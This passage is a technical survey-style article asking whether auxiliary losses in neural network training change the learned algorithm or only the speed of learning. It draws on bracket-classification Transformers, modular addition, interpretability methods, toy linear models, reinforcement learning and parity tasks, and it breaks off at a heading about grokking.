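# Do auxiliary training objectives change the mechanism a network learns, or only how fast it learns?

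## What would count as a changed mechanism, and how could one tell?

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, to reduce a loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The loss for the task the network is meant to perform is its main objective. Engineers often add a second loss during training, called an auxiliary objective, which has no role once the network is in use. For example, a network learning to translate might also be trained to label each word's part of speech. Engineers usually justify the extra loss by a better score or a shorter training run. Neither result shows whether the network now computes its answers differently. That difference can matter a great deal, because two networks that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

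Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 such networks in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. The networks were small Transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) that learned to label strings of brackets True or False. Half of the training strings were properly nested, like (()()), and labeled True. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were labeled False. Two rules fit this data perfectly. One checks only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The other also checks that no closing bracket comes before its partner. The training data included no strings on which the rules disagree, such as )(.

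All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind they were trained on, but their answers differed on 1,000 strings of the kind missing from training. Sixty-six networks labelled every string True, as the counting rule requires, and 28 labelled at least 90% of them False, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 followed a third rule, labelling a string True if it starts with an opening bracket and False otherwise. Given )()(, a counting network outputs True and a first-symbol network outputs False, though their ordinary test scores don't distinguish them.

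Language models vary in the same way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their seed, which determines the random starting weights and data order. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

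Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are of a kind absent from training. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but fails on OOD inputs where the intended rule still works. For example, word overlap between two sentences is a shortcut for judging whether one implies the other. Whether counting is a shortcut for the bracket task depends on which rule the trainer intended, since the training data fit both.

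### The added loss and four things it might do

With an auxiliary objective, the total loss becomes

L = L_main + λL_aux

where λ is a number, zero or greater, that sets how much the second term counts. At λ = 0 training is ordinary.

The second term comes in several forms. A side task gives the network another label to predict, usually through an extra output layer that engineers discard after training. A penalty on activations (the numbers a network's units produce as they process an input) raises the loss for some patterns of activity, such as many units being active at once. An intermediate target requires the network to predict or represent a quantity computed on the way to the answer, such as the carry digit in an addition. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution, while outcome supervision gives it only on the final answer. In reinforcement learning, the feedback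 is a reward to raise instead of a loss to lower, so the sign is reversed but the formula is otherwise the same.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, is closely related to auxiliary objectives. In the bracket experiment, 18 of the 30 one-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained without weight decay followed the first-symbol rule, while all 60 trained with it followed the counting rule. In two-layer networks, weight decay favoured the nesting rule instead. The penalty changed which rule the networks learned, even though accuracy on familiar strings stayed at 99% or more throughout.

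Suppose a researcher adds an intermediate target to the bracket task by also training the network to predict the depth after each symbol. Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. It looks useful to teach because a string is properly nested if its depth never goes below zero and ends at zero. With this target, a network that would have learned the nesting rule anyway might learn it sooner, for example in half the steps. The target might also change which solution the network learns, so that it checks the nesting when it would otherwise have only counted brackets. Both solutions fit the training data equally well, so the score on test strings like the training ones would not show that change.

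On a harder task, the added loss might lead to a solution that ordinary training does not reach within the budget of steps and data, and the main score would then go from failure to success. Alternatively, the network might meet the auxiliary target with a computation that the answer does not use. For example, some units might track depth and feed the extra output layer, while the True or False answer still comes from a count. The auxiliary loss would fall and the depth predictions would be excellent, but the mechanism behind the answer would be the same as without the auxiliary loss.

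The first two results both appear in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), which changed the weighting of the training data rather than the loss function. In a language model with three million parameters, giving certain tokens extra weight made the induction circuit, a set of attention heads that continues repeated sequences, form earlier. Giving those tokens less weight made it form late or not at all. On the bracket task, reweighting changed the share of networks that counted and the share that checked nesting, even though both rules reach a perfect training loss. Reweighting data can therefore affect timing in one setting and which algorithm a network learns in another.

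Whether an auxiliary objective counts as a quicker route to a solution or the only route depends on how long one trains without it. Some networks show grokking, which means they start to succeed on held-out examples long after they have fitted their training examples. Such a run looks like a failure at one checkpoint and a success at a much later one. Anyone who claims that ordinary training never finds a solution therefore has to say how long it ran.

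### Algorithm, circuit and features

A network that "works differently" may have a different algorithm, a different circuit or different features. An algorithm is the procedure a network carries out, regardless of which units carry it out. A circuit is the particular set of neurons, attention heads (the parts of a Transformer that move information between positions) and weights that carries out an algorithm in one network. Features are the properties of the input that the procedure uses. Two image classifiers might weigh the evidence for "cow" in the same way, but if one uses the animal's outline and the other uses the grass behind it, they would fail on different photographs.

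The mechanism that matters for auxiliary objectives is the algorithm a network runs, together with the input features it uses. Two networks that run the same algorithm on the same features, but in different neurons, share a mechanism and differ only in their circuits. Such differences are common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what networks compute internally, describes cases where the components that carry out an algorithm change during training while the algorithm stays the same.

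How finely to describe an algorithm is a further choice, and it can reverse the verdict. The standard illustration is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by n, as with hours on a clock face. Small networks that learn this task place each number a on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n))

where f is a frequency that the network picks up in training. As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains, Zhong and colleagues had found in 2023 that networks then go on in two ways. A "clock" network adds the angles and lands on the point for a + b. That requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A "pizza" network simply adds the two points as vectors, which needs no multiplication, but the length of the resulting vector depends on how far apart the two numbers are.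 Zhong and colleagues used that dependence as one of two measurements to tell the types apart.

By this account, clock and pizza are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined networks of both types and found that they follow the same procedure at a more abstract level. Neurons that share a frequency respond to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. In a pizza network that works modulo 59, a neuron of frequency 15 that responds strongly to *a* also responds strongly to *a* + 4 and *a* − 4, since 59/15 is about 3.93. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to one such set, and several groups together leave a single candidate. This is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows that a number can be identified from its remainders under several suitable divisors. So if an auxiliary loss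 turned clock networks into pizza networks, it would change the algorithm at the more detailed level but not at the more abstract one. Because both types can answer every sum correctly, testing only their answers would miss the change.

### Probes, patching, ablation and unfamiliar inputs

A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations, such as the bracket depth after each symbol. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain that quantity, but the network may not use it. Probe success is even weaker evidence of use when the auxiliary objective trained the network to predict the same quantity. A network that has learned to predict depth holds depth somewhere in its activations, so a successful depth probe shows little more than that the auxiliary loss went down.

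Even the presence of a quantity needs checking, because a flexible probe may compute the quantity itself. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a check that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. Researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, then subtract its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity may explain the result. In the extreme case, Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that a researcher with a complex enough mapping can match even a network with random weights to any algorithm they choose.

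To learn whether the answer depends on something, one has to interfere with it. Activation patching replaces the activations of some component with those from a run on another input. If M is a measure of the output, such as the score for the correct label, the effect of patching component S on input x is

effect(S, x) = M(x) − M(x with S replaced)

In the bracket case, a researcher would run the network on a nested string and on a badly ordered one, then copy a single attention head's activations from the second run into the first. If the answer switches from True to False, that is direct evidence that those activations influence it. This evidence applies only to the chosen component, position and pair of inputs. Barez and colleagues also warn that an intervention may produce the expected change through a pathway the network does not normally use.

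Ablation takes information out instead of swapping it, by setting activations to zero, to their average, or to something equally uninformative. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour degrades without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit carries uninformative activations. By the estimate of Barez and colleagues a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour, and rarely is one small, necessary and sufficient all at once. A finer version, amnesic probing, starts from the direction w that a probe reads in the activations h and removes only the component of h that lies along it:

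h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

The natural way to test whether the answer uses an auxiliary target such as depth is to remove the direction that represents depth and check whether the True or False output gets worse. If it does, the answer depended on something along that direction, although the removal may also have damaged other information. If it doesn't, the target may be unused, or a second copy of the information may have survived elsewhere in the network.

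The bracket networks show why that last caveat matters. Li and colleagues made every attention head spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by 0.6% on average. The same change had large effects on unfamiliar strings, and the two sets of effects correlated only weakly, at 0.24. The output can therefore depend on a component for some inputs even if that component looks dispensable on familiar ones. If the researchers had tested only familiar strings, they would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered.

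They also found attention heads whose patterns followed the nesting structure of the string, and the presence of these heads predicted which rule a network had learned. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the unfamiliar strings by the nesting rule. Yet when the researchers ablated one type of these heads, the networks followed the nesting rule more closely, which suggests that those heads had been interfering with it. A structure can therefore be a reliable marker of a mechanism without being part of it. This is a problem for any study that treats the appearance of a tidy attention pattern under an auxiliary loss as proof that the network now uses that pattern to produce its answer.

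OOD tests need no access to a network's internals, and they measure what people usually care about. If two networks give systematically different answers on unfamiliar inputs, they compute different functions. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two different algorithms may give the same answers on all the inputs tested. Even when networks disagree, the different answer may come from a mechanism that the network doesn't use on familiar inputs. None of the 18 first-symbol networks used the first-symbol rule on familiar strings, where it gets half of the False cases wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it on familiar inputs but not on others.

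### What a controlled comparison needs

The first thing to account for is the random seed, because changing it can produce the same effect that a study hopes to attribute to the added loss. Li and colleagues trained 15 networks per setting, from five sets of starting weights and three data orders. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or only the data order moved OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. When seeds matter this much, comparing one ordinary run with one auxiliary run is almost useless. A study can instead compare the share of runs that end in each mechanism. For example, 18 of 30 runs followed the first symbol without weight decay, compared with 0 of 60 with it. Larger models seem to vary less across seeds. Barez and colleagues report that in language models most capabilities appear at similar stages across seeds, though some runs differ substantially.

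Comparison at an equal number of steps is fair to the budget and unfair to the question. If the auxiliary loss speeds learning up, then at step 10,000 one network has finished and the other is halfway, and a difference in mechanism between them may be nothing more than a difference in progress. Comparison at equal main loss removes this confusion. The theory that Wang and Murfet draw on shows how much small differences in loss can matter. For a Bayesian learner with n training examples, the odds between two solutions A and B are approximately

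log odds of A over B = n(L_B − L_A) + (c_B − c_A) log n

where L is the loss of each solution and c its complexity, which is lower when the weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss. At equal loss the first term vanishes and the simpler solution wins. Otherwise the first term soon dominates. With 200,000 examples log n is about 12, so a gap in loss of only 0.001 counts for as much as a gap in complexity of 16. Whether gradient descent picks the solutions that a Bayesian learner would is still a hypothesis, as Wang and Murfet acknowledge, but the caution about loss does not depend on it.

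Comparing networks at equal loss is not always enough either. Bracket networks that end up with the nesting rule often settle into it long after their accuracy on familiar strings has levelled off. Two networks could therefore match in steps and loss, follow different rules when tested, and follow the same rule a few hundred thousand examples later. The solution, which takes a lot of compute, is to train both networks until their out-of-distribution behaviour stops changing and report the whole curve.

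A further control replaces the auxiliary target with a meaningless one of the same form. Any added loss changes the size and direction of the weight updates, and it may also shrink the weights or inject noise. Any of these effects can help regardless of the target. If random depth labels help as much as true ones, the benefit did not come from the depth information. A coherent but irrelevant target is a stricter test than a random one because the network can learn it properly. The modular-addition experiments in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) use both random and coherent but irrelevant targets.

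Another test is to remove the auxiliary loss partway through training. A network trained with both losses is copied midway, and one copy continues with the auxiliary loss while the other continues without it. If the copy without it returns to the ordinary solution, the auxiliary loss was maintaining the new mechanism. If the mechanism stays, it is stable under the main objective alone, and the auxiliary loss mattered for reaching it. Barez and colleagues call this a forked-run experiment and describe results suggesting that the timing of the fork matters. Degraded training data early in a run can leave permanent deficits that the same degradation later does not. Runs that split early may end in separate regions of low loss, whereas runs that split late tend to stay in the same one.

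Researchers check whether two networks lie in separate regions by moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measuring the loss along the way. If the loss rises in between, there is a barrier. Researchers tested the 100 copies of BERT this way, and according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a barrier separated the copies that used syntax from those that relied on overlapping words. A barrier is therefore a useful hint that two networks use different mechanisms, but the absence of one doesn't guarantee that their mechanisms are the same. Because neurons can trade places without changing the output, a barrier may also come from a difference in their order unless the researcher lines them up first.

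### When several explanations fit one network

All of this assumes that one can identify a network's mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many equivalent ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

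They first listed every part of the network that could do the task alone and found 85 such circuits with perfect accuracy. For each circuit, they then counted the ways to interpret its units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activations. There were about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, and more than 45,000 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where intervening on the units had exactly the effects that the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

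More than one explanation of a network can meet the accepted standards, which is called the identifiability problem. A researcher who finds algorithm A in the ordinary network and algorithm B in the one trained with an auxiliary objective may therefore just have picked different explanations from two overlapping sets of valid ones. In a second experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained networks on one to six logic gates at once, and the number of valid explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. So an auxiliary task may reduce the number of valid explanations without changing how the network computes the main answer.

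An explanation may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility of judging explanations by how useful they are for prediction or control. By that standard, it is enough that an explanation of the auxiliary network correctly predicts its answers on new inputs where the ordinary network's explanation predicts different ones. The XOR networks are also tiny, and nobody knows how many rival explanations would fit a large language model. However, Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

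Another response is to stop asking which algorithm each network runs and ask only whether two networks run the same one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their procedure, Congruity, estimates this without spelling out either interpretation. For each network it makes variants by altering components that earlier tests found to have no bearing on the behaviour, so a variant should keep its parent's mechanism. It then measures how well a linear map converts the internal representations of one network into those of another. If two networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be no closer to it than the other network is, and the comparison comes out like a coin toss. If they do not, the variant wins nearly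 every time. The score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is the number of comparisons that the variant wins. A fair coin gives 1 and a constant winner gives 0.

To test the measure on cases with known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six Transformers by hand to judge whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the numbers and two count them. They generated 100 variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same program scored high. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 against each other on average, and sorting against counting scored 0.01, so the measure detects partial similarity as well as identity. They then compared GPT2 and Pythia, two families of older language models. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits to work out that "When John and Mary went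 to the store, John gave the drink to" should end in "Mary". Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs across the families scored higher than expected, for reasons that remain unclear.

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect representations with interpretations. If d is the distance between two networks' representations, the distance between their interpretations is at least

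(d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (K + 1)

Here Δ bounds how much the networks' outputs differ, δ₁ and δ₂ measure how imperfectly a linear map converts each network's layers into its output, and K is the maximum rate at which the representations can change with the circuit. Very different representations therefore imply different interpretations, after allowing for slack in the bound. The converse bound is looser. Similar representations imply similar interpretations only to the extent that each interpretation is specific, because a vague one, such as "it checks the brackets somehow", can be implemented in many different ways.

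No experiment in the paper compares networks that differ only in training loss, which is the comparison needed to study auxiliary objectives. The natural baseline would be the score between two ordinary networks trained from different seeds, because a score between an ordinary and an auxiliary network is hard to interpret without knowing how low scores can fall by chance. The method also needs a circuit for each network before it can identify which components are safe to alter, which reintroduces some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found. The hardest case would be a depth signal that the network never uses to produce its answer. Such a signal changes the internal representations, and Congruity can discount it only if the variants happen to disturb the units that carry it.

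## Why might an added loss change the solution and not only the speed?

Suppose the auxiliary loss is simply a multiple of the main one, L_aux = cL_main. The total loss is then (1 + λc)L_main. Under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights w move according to

dw/dt = −(1 + λc)∇L_main

where ∇L_main is the gradient, the direction in which the main loss rises fastest. The weights follow the path they would have followed anyway, only 1 + λc times as fast. With λc = 1 training takes half as long, and doubling the learning rate would have done the same.

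Doubling the loss would do almost nothing for many networks, because engineers often train them with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of its size. Both double, so the step hardly changes. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) confirmed this in a small experiment and found no such invariance in plain stochastic gradient descent. When two different losses share weights, Adam is only partly insensitive to their scale, because enlarging one loss also turns the combined gradient towards that loss's gradient.

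Noise makes the picture less tidy. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, study a student network that learns to copy a teacher network from noisy labels. The teacher has a second output, which serves as the auxiliary task, and the student's best solution is the same with or without it. If the two tasks are identical and the auxiliary one has weight β against a main weight of 1, the learning rate effectively rises by a factor of 1 + β. The label noise effectively falls, because the second label brings its own independent noise and the two partly cancel. For linear networks with a small learning rate, the final error relative to training on the main task alone is

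(1 + β²)/(1 + β)

The error is lowest at β = √2 − 1, about 0.41, where it is 17% smaller than at β = 0. The gain disappears at β = 1. So an added loss can improve the final score even when the network settles around exactly the same solution.

Doubling the main loss without changing the weight decay has the same effect on the endpoint as halving the decay. Since weight decay changed which rule the bracket networks learned, even adding a copy of the main loss could in principle change the rule a network learns.

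### Two weights and a choice the data leave open

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example x₁ = x₂ and the correct answer is y = x₁. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly, so the data cannot determine how much the model should rely on each input. This is underspecification, the subject of D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The bracket networks and the 100 copies of BERT were larger cases.

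Something other than the data has to settle the matter. Suppose training includes a ridge penalty, μ(w₁² + w₂²), with μ so small that the model still fits almost exactly. Among the weights that fit, the penalty is lowest at (0.5, 0.5). Now add an auxiliary loss λw₂² with λ = 9μ. The combined penalty is μw₁² + 10μw₂², which is lowest where w₁ is ten times w₂, at (10/11, 1/11). In general

w₁ = (μ + λ)/(2μ + λ), w₂ = μ/(2μ + λ)

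On the unfamiliar input (1, −1), the first model outputs 0 and the second about 0.82, though both fit the training data. The split depends only on the ratio of λ to μ, so making both a million times smaller would not change the output on (1, −1). An auxiliary loss can be too small to show up in the training score and still determine the model's output on unfamiliar inputs.

Without either penalty, gradient descent still ends at one particular solution. Because x₁ = x₂, the two weights always receive the same gradient, so the difference between them never changes. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and training that starts from (0.6, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.2). This is implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of the equally good solutions and not others. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) restates a theorem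 by Soudry and colleagues, which shows that gradient descent on linear classifiers tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. In the two-weight model, adding a duplicate of the main loss doesn't change the bias, because the duplicate also pushes both weights equally. The term λw₂² pushes only w₂, so without a ridge penalty, any λ above zero would eventually bring the weights to (1, 0).

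### Targets on which both rules agree

An extra label does not always change the solution. For example, the two-weight model could have a second output, v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), trained to equal 3x₁ on the same data. Setting v = 3 fits this target for every split of the weights, so the new label rules none of them out. Adding the example (x₁, x₂) = (1, 0) with auxiliary target 3 would leave w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 as the only weights that fit all the targets.

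The depth target in the bracket task has the same weakness. A network that predicts depth perfectly could still use either the nesting rule or the counting rule, which only requires the last depth to be zero.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, give this idea a formal measure. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written steps between a question and its answer.) For two hypotheses h₁ and h₂, each of which produces steps and an answer, the information is

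I(h₁, h₂) = −log P(same steps and same answer)

where P is the probability over training inputs. If the hypotheses always agree, I is zero and no amount of data separates them. If they differ, the number of examples needed scales as 1/I. Imagine two hypotheses whose answers differ on 1% of inputs but whose steps differ on half of them, including that 1%. Answers alone give I ≈ 0.01, and steps give 0.69, so a learner that sees the steps needs roughly 70 times fewer examples. The theory in this form concerns errors on familiar inputs. It shows when steps speed up the elimination of wrong hypotheses, and for rules that differ only on unfamiliar inputs it shows when the steps are no help.

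Research on neuro-symbolic systems, in which a network recognises concepts and fixed logical rules turn them into an answer, has reached similar results by counting solutions. Such a system can get every answer right with the wrong concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows that training on several tasks rules out any set of concepts that fails on even one of them. Labelling the concepts directly also sharply reduces the number of unintended solutions, but removing them all takes a substantial amount of labelling, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023).

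### How a second task makes some features cheaper

Even when an auxiliary task rules nothing out, it can make one solution cheaper than another. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked out this effect for two simple architectures. One is the diagonal linear network, where the coefficient of each input feature is the product of a hidden weight and an output weight. With two tasks, the hidden weight h is shared and each task has its own output weight. If a feature has coefficient a in the auxiliary task and m in the main one, the output weights must be a/h and m/h, and the sum of squared weights is

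h² + (a² + m²)/h²

The best choice of h reduces this to 2√(a² + m²). Summing over all features gives a penalty called the group lasso.

A main coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if the auxiliary task ignores the feature, but only 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83, if the auxiliary task already uses the feature with coefficient 1. In the two-weight problem without an auxiliary task, all splits between x₁ and x₂ with nonnegative weights tie at a penalty of 2. Suppose we add an auxiliary task that needs only x₁ and has its own data, in which x₁ and x₂ vary separately. The main solution with the lowest penalty is then (1, 0), which outputs 1 on the input (1, −1). The auxiliary task breaks the tie even though the main task's data are unchanged and the auxiliary loss does not involve the main task's output weights.

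Lippl and Lindsey also studied pretraining, where a network learns the auxiliary task first and the main task afterwards. In diagonal linear networks, this biases the network more strongly towards reusing features than training on both tasks at once. The more the penalty favours features from the auxiliary task, the less it favours using few features. Rescaling the weights between the two phases can produce a middle regime, in which the network reuses a small subset of the features it learned earlier.

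Their experiments with student and teacher networks fit the theory. Pretraining and joint training both beat training on the main task alone when the tasks shared features. When the features were only similar (a cosine similarity of 0.9), pretraining still helped networks with one hidden layer, but joint training helped only when main-task examples were scarce. In an image classification experiment on CIFAR-100, the main task used two of the 100 categories and the auxiliary task used the other 98. Both methods helped a convolutional network, but only pretraining helped a Vision Transformer.

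The derivation for joint training covers linear networks and networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which Lippl and Lindsey defend as a heuristic for gradient descent from small starting weights. They measured accuracy and the dimensionality of the representations in the image networks, but these measurements don't show whether the added task changed the visual features the networks used for each answer.

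### Auxiliary predictions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, rewards may be so rare that the main objective hardly shapes the network. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analysed how the agent's representation, a list of numbers for each state of its environment, changes during training. The agent estimates a state's value, the future reward it expects from there, as a weighted sum of those numbers. If no reward ever arrives, the agent can predict a value of zero by shrinking the weights, and the representation then stops changing.

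They then let the agent make many predictions from the same representation, each with its own random weights. As the number of predictions goes to infinity, and with no reward, the representation Φ at time t is

Φ_t = exp(−t(I − γP))Φ₀

where P contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another, I is the identity matrix, and γ, just below 1, discounts later rewards. A pattern across states that is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue κ shrinks at the rate 1 − γκ. With γ = 0.99, a pattern with κ = 0.9 keeps about a third of its size at t = 10, while one with κ = 0 keeps less than a ten-thousandth. What survives longest is therefore the set of patterns that change least as the agent moves around.

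The representation still shrinks to zero in the end. To prevent this, Lyle and Rowland gave each prediction a random reward to forecast. The representation then converges to something other than zero that reflects how the environment's states connect. Forecasting any reward, even a random one, requires information about which states follow which. The network can therefore learn something real from random targets, which complicates using meaningless targets as a control.

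The proof keeps the prediction weights fixed. When the researchers trained those weights as well, in a small grid world with four rooms, the features first resembled the predicted smooth patterns but later converged to jagged ones. On Atari games, the random-reward task generally did well where rewards were sparse, notably in Montezuma's Revenge, but was unstable in Seaquest. Results for other auxiliary predictions are also mixed. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), training agents to predict their own next internal state was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the benefit mainly to cases where the target matters for the task and the agent cannot read it off the current observation. To predict such a target, the agent must remember or infer something it might never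 have learned from the reward alone.

### Parity, and solutions that ordinary training cannot find

Another obstacle arises when a solution exists but the main loss gives almost no indication of where it is. The standard example is parity. The network receives a string of d bits and must determine whether a hidden subset of d/2 positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Knowing all but one of the relevant bits is no better than knowing none, so a partly correct guess at the subset does not reduce the loss. With 32 bits, there are about 600 million subsets of size 16.

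In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) added targets for the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the answer. Each target depends on only two earlier values. They proved that a simple recurrent network can then reach any desired accuracy in a number of updates that grows polynomially with d. Without the targets, the network does no better than chance unless the number of updates grows exponentially. They also proved that, with enough sub-task targets, a network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from answers alone.

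The same gap appeared in Transformers the size of BERT. With 32 bits, a model trained on answers alone had learned nothing after more than two million steps, while one trained with the intermediate targets learned easily. The impossibility result for parity covers full gradient descent but not stochastic gradient descent from specially designed starting weights. In the positive result, the number of intermediate targets grows with d, and the paper leaves open whether a few would be enough.

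A more serious limitation for auxiliary objectives is that the network in this theorem outputs every intermediate parity when it is used, so the steps are not only a training aid. Two results from 2026 overcome this limitation for parity by removing the steps during training.

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) first trains a network to output every running parity, where step t is the parity of the first t relevant bits. The first step equals a single input bit, so the network can find it by comparing the d input bits. Each later step adds one more bit to a parity the network has already learned. Training then removes the steps one at a time from the beginning, until the network computes the full parity in a single pass. The paper proves that this works for a simplified one-layer Transformer in time polynomial in d. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize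 Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a network with several layers, removing the steps in larger blocks so that a parity of k bits needs only log₂ k stages.

Both proofs use setups that make learning much easier. The one-layer network has a fixed function that returns 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, so training only has to find which bits to add up. The multi-layer network has a fixed function that multiplies pairs of bits, and its attention is restricted to match the levels of the calculation. Both networks round their weights to whole numbers between stages.

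The one-layer proof also shows that a network can end up with a different algorithm from the one it was taught. The network starts by updating the parity one bit at a time and ends by adding all the relevant bits at once and checking whether the total is odd. Experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that something similar can happen without the fixed functions. They trained Transformers to keep a running total modulo n over 15 to 25 inputs. Training on final answers alone failed, but training with written steps succeeded on both familiar inputs and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which had unusual sums. They then removed the steps gradually, using a curriculum that Deng and colleagues had introduced in 2024 and applied to multiplication. Many networks still answered familiar inputs correctly, but far fewer did well on the OOD inputs. Even one-layer networks could succeed, and these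 can't have been copying the original steps layer by layer.

A gradual curriculum may not be essential. In another parity experiment, with 12 relevant bits out of 25, the researchers supplied the running parities as hints in extra inputs. From the start of training, they mixed examples with many, few or no hints. The network learned to answer without hints, while training without any hints failed.

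### Learning the steps without learning the procedure

Step targets can also be underspecified. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, trained a simplified attention model to imitate gradient descent on linear regression problems. Given one estimate, the model must produce the next. At test time it applies the learned update repeatedly, for more steps than the training examples contained.

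Whether it can continue correctly depends on how much the training steps pin down. With problems of dimension D, M training problems and K teacher steps in each, the model recovers true gradient descent if

M(K − 1)/D > max(1, D/L)

where L is the number of examples that come with each problem. The first step always starts from zero and tells the model nothing about how to update a nonzero estimate, hence K − 1. With D = 100, K = 2 and at least 100 examples per problem, the model needs more than 100 training problems. Below the threshold many update rules fit every teacher step, and a vanishingly small ridge penalty selects among them, as in the two-weight model. The selected rule may be harmless, or its errors may grow exponentially as the model continues. When each problem comes with few examples, additional step data can even make long runs worse before making them better. The exact results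 hold for very large D and a model with one trainable matrix, though the same pattern appeared in experiments with fuller attention models.

No training signal can help a network compute something its architecture can't. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a Transformer which answers in a fixed number of passes has a maximum accuracy on each task, however it was trained. This maximum is no obstacle for parity, because a shallow network can count. But for multiplying out a long sequence of elements from a certain group of 60 permutations, the maximum is chance. Small Transformers that wrote out the running product solved every length tested, up to 128 elements, and fell to chance when the researchers erased the written product. Without written steps, accuracy collapsed once the input was too long for the network's depth.

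### What the theory predicts

An auxiliary loss should not change the solution if its gradient on the shared weights points the same way as the main one, or if the main data and the existing biases already determine the mechanism. Networks trained with and without it should then give the same answers on unfamiliar inputs once both have finished training. The auxiliary loss can still change the outcome when training on the main task alone gets stuck. Milanesio and colleagues saw training from some starting weights reach the solution only with the auxiliary task, even though the best solution was the same in both cases.

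Selection should occur when several mechanisms fit the main data about equally well and the added loss gives one of them a lower total loss than the others. The main score should barely change, but answers on unfamiliar inputs should shift by an amount that depends on λ, weight decay and the starting weights. Removing the auxiliary loss partway through training may or may not reverse this shift. In the two-weight model with a ridge penalty, the weights would drift back from (10/11, 1/11) to (0.5, 0.5). Without the ridge penalty, they would stay where they are, because the main loss is constant along the line of solutions.

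An added loss should help a network learn a solution it otherwise wouldn't when the answer depends jointly on many parts of the input, the intermediate targets break that dependence into small steps, and the network is deep enough to compute the answer. Under these conditions, ordinary training should fail across seeds even in long runs, and adding targets with scrambled steps should not make it succeed. Success with the correct targets still wouldn't show which algorithm the network learned, since a network that no longer outputs the intermediate steps may compute the answer another way.

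## In grokking, does an auxiliary loss only shorten the wait?

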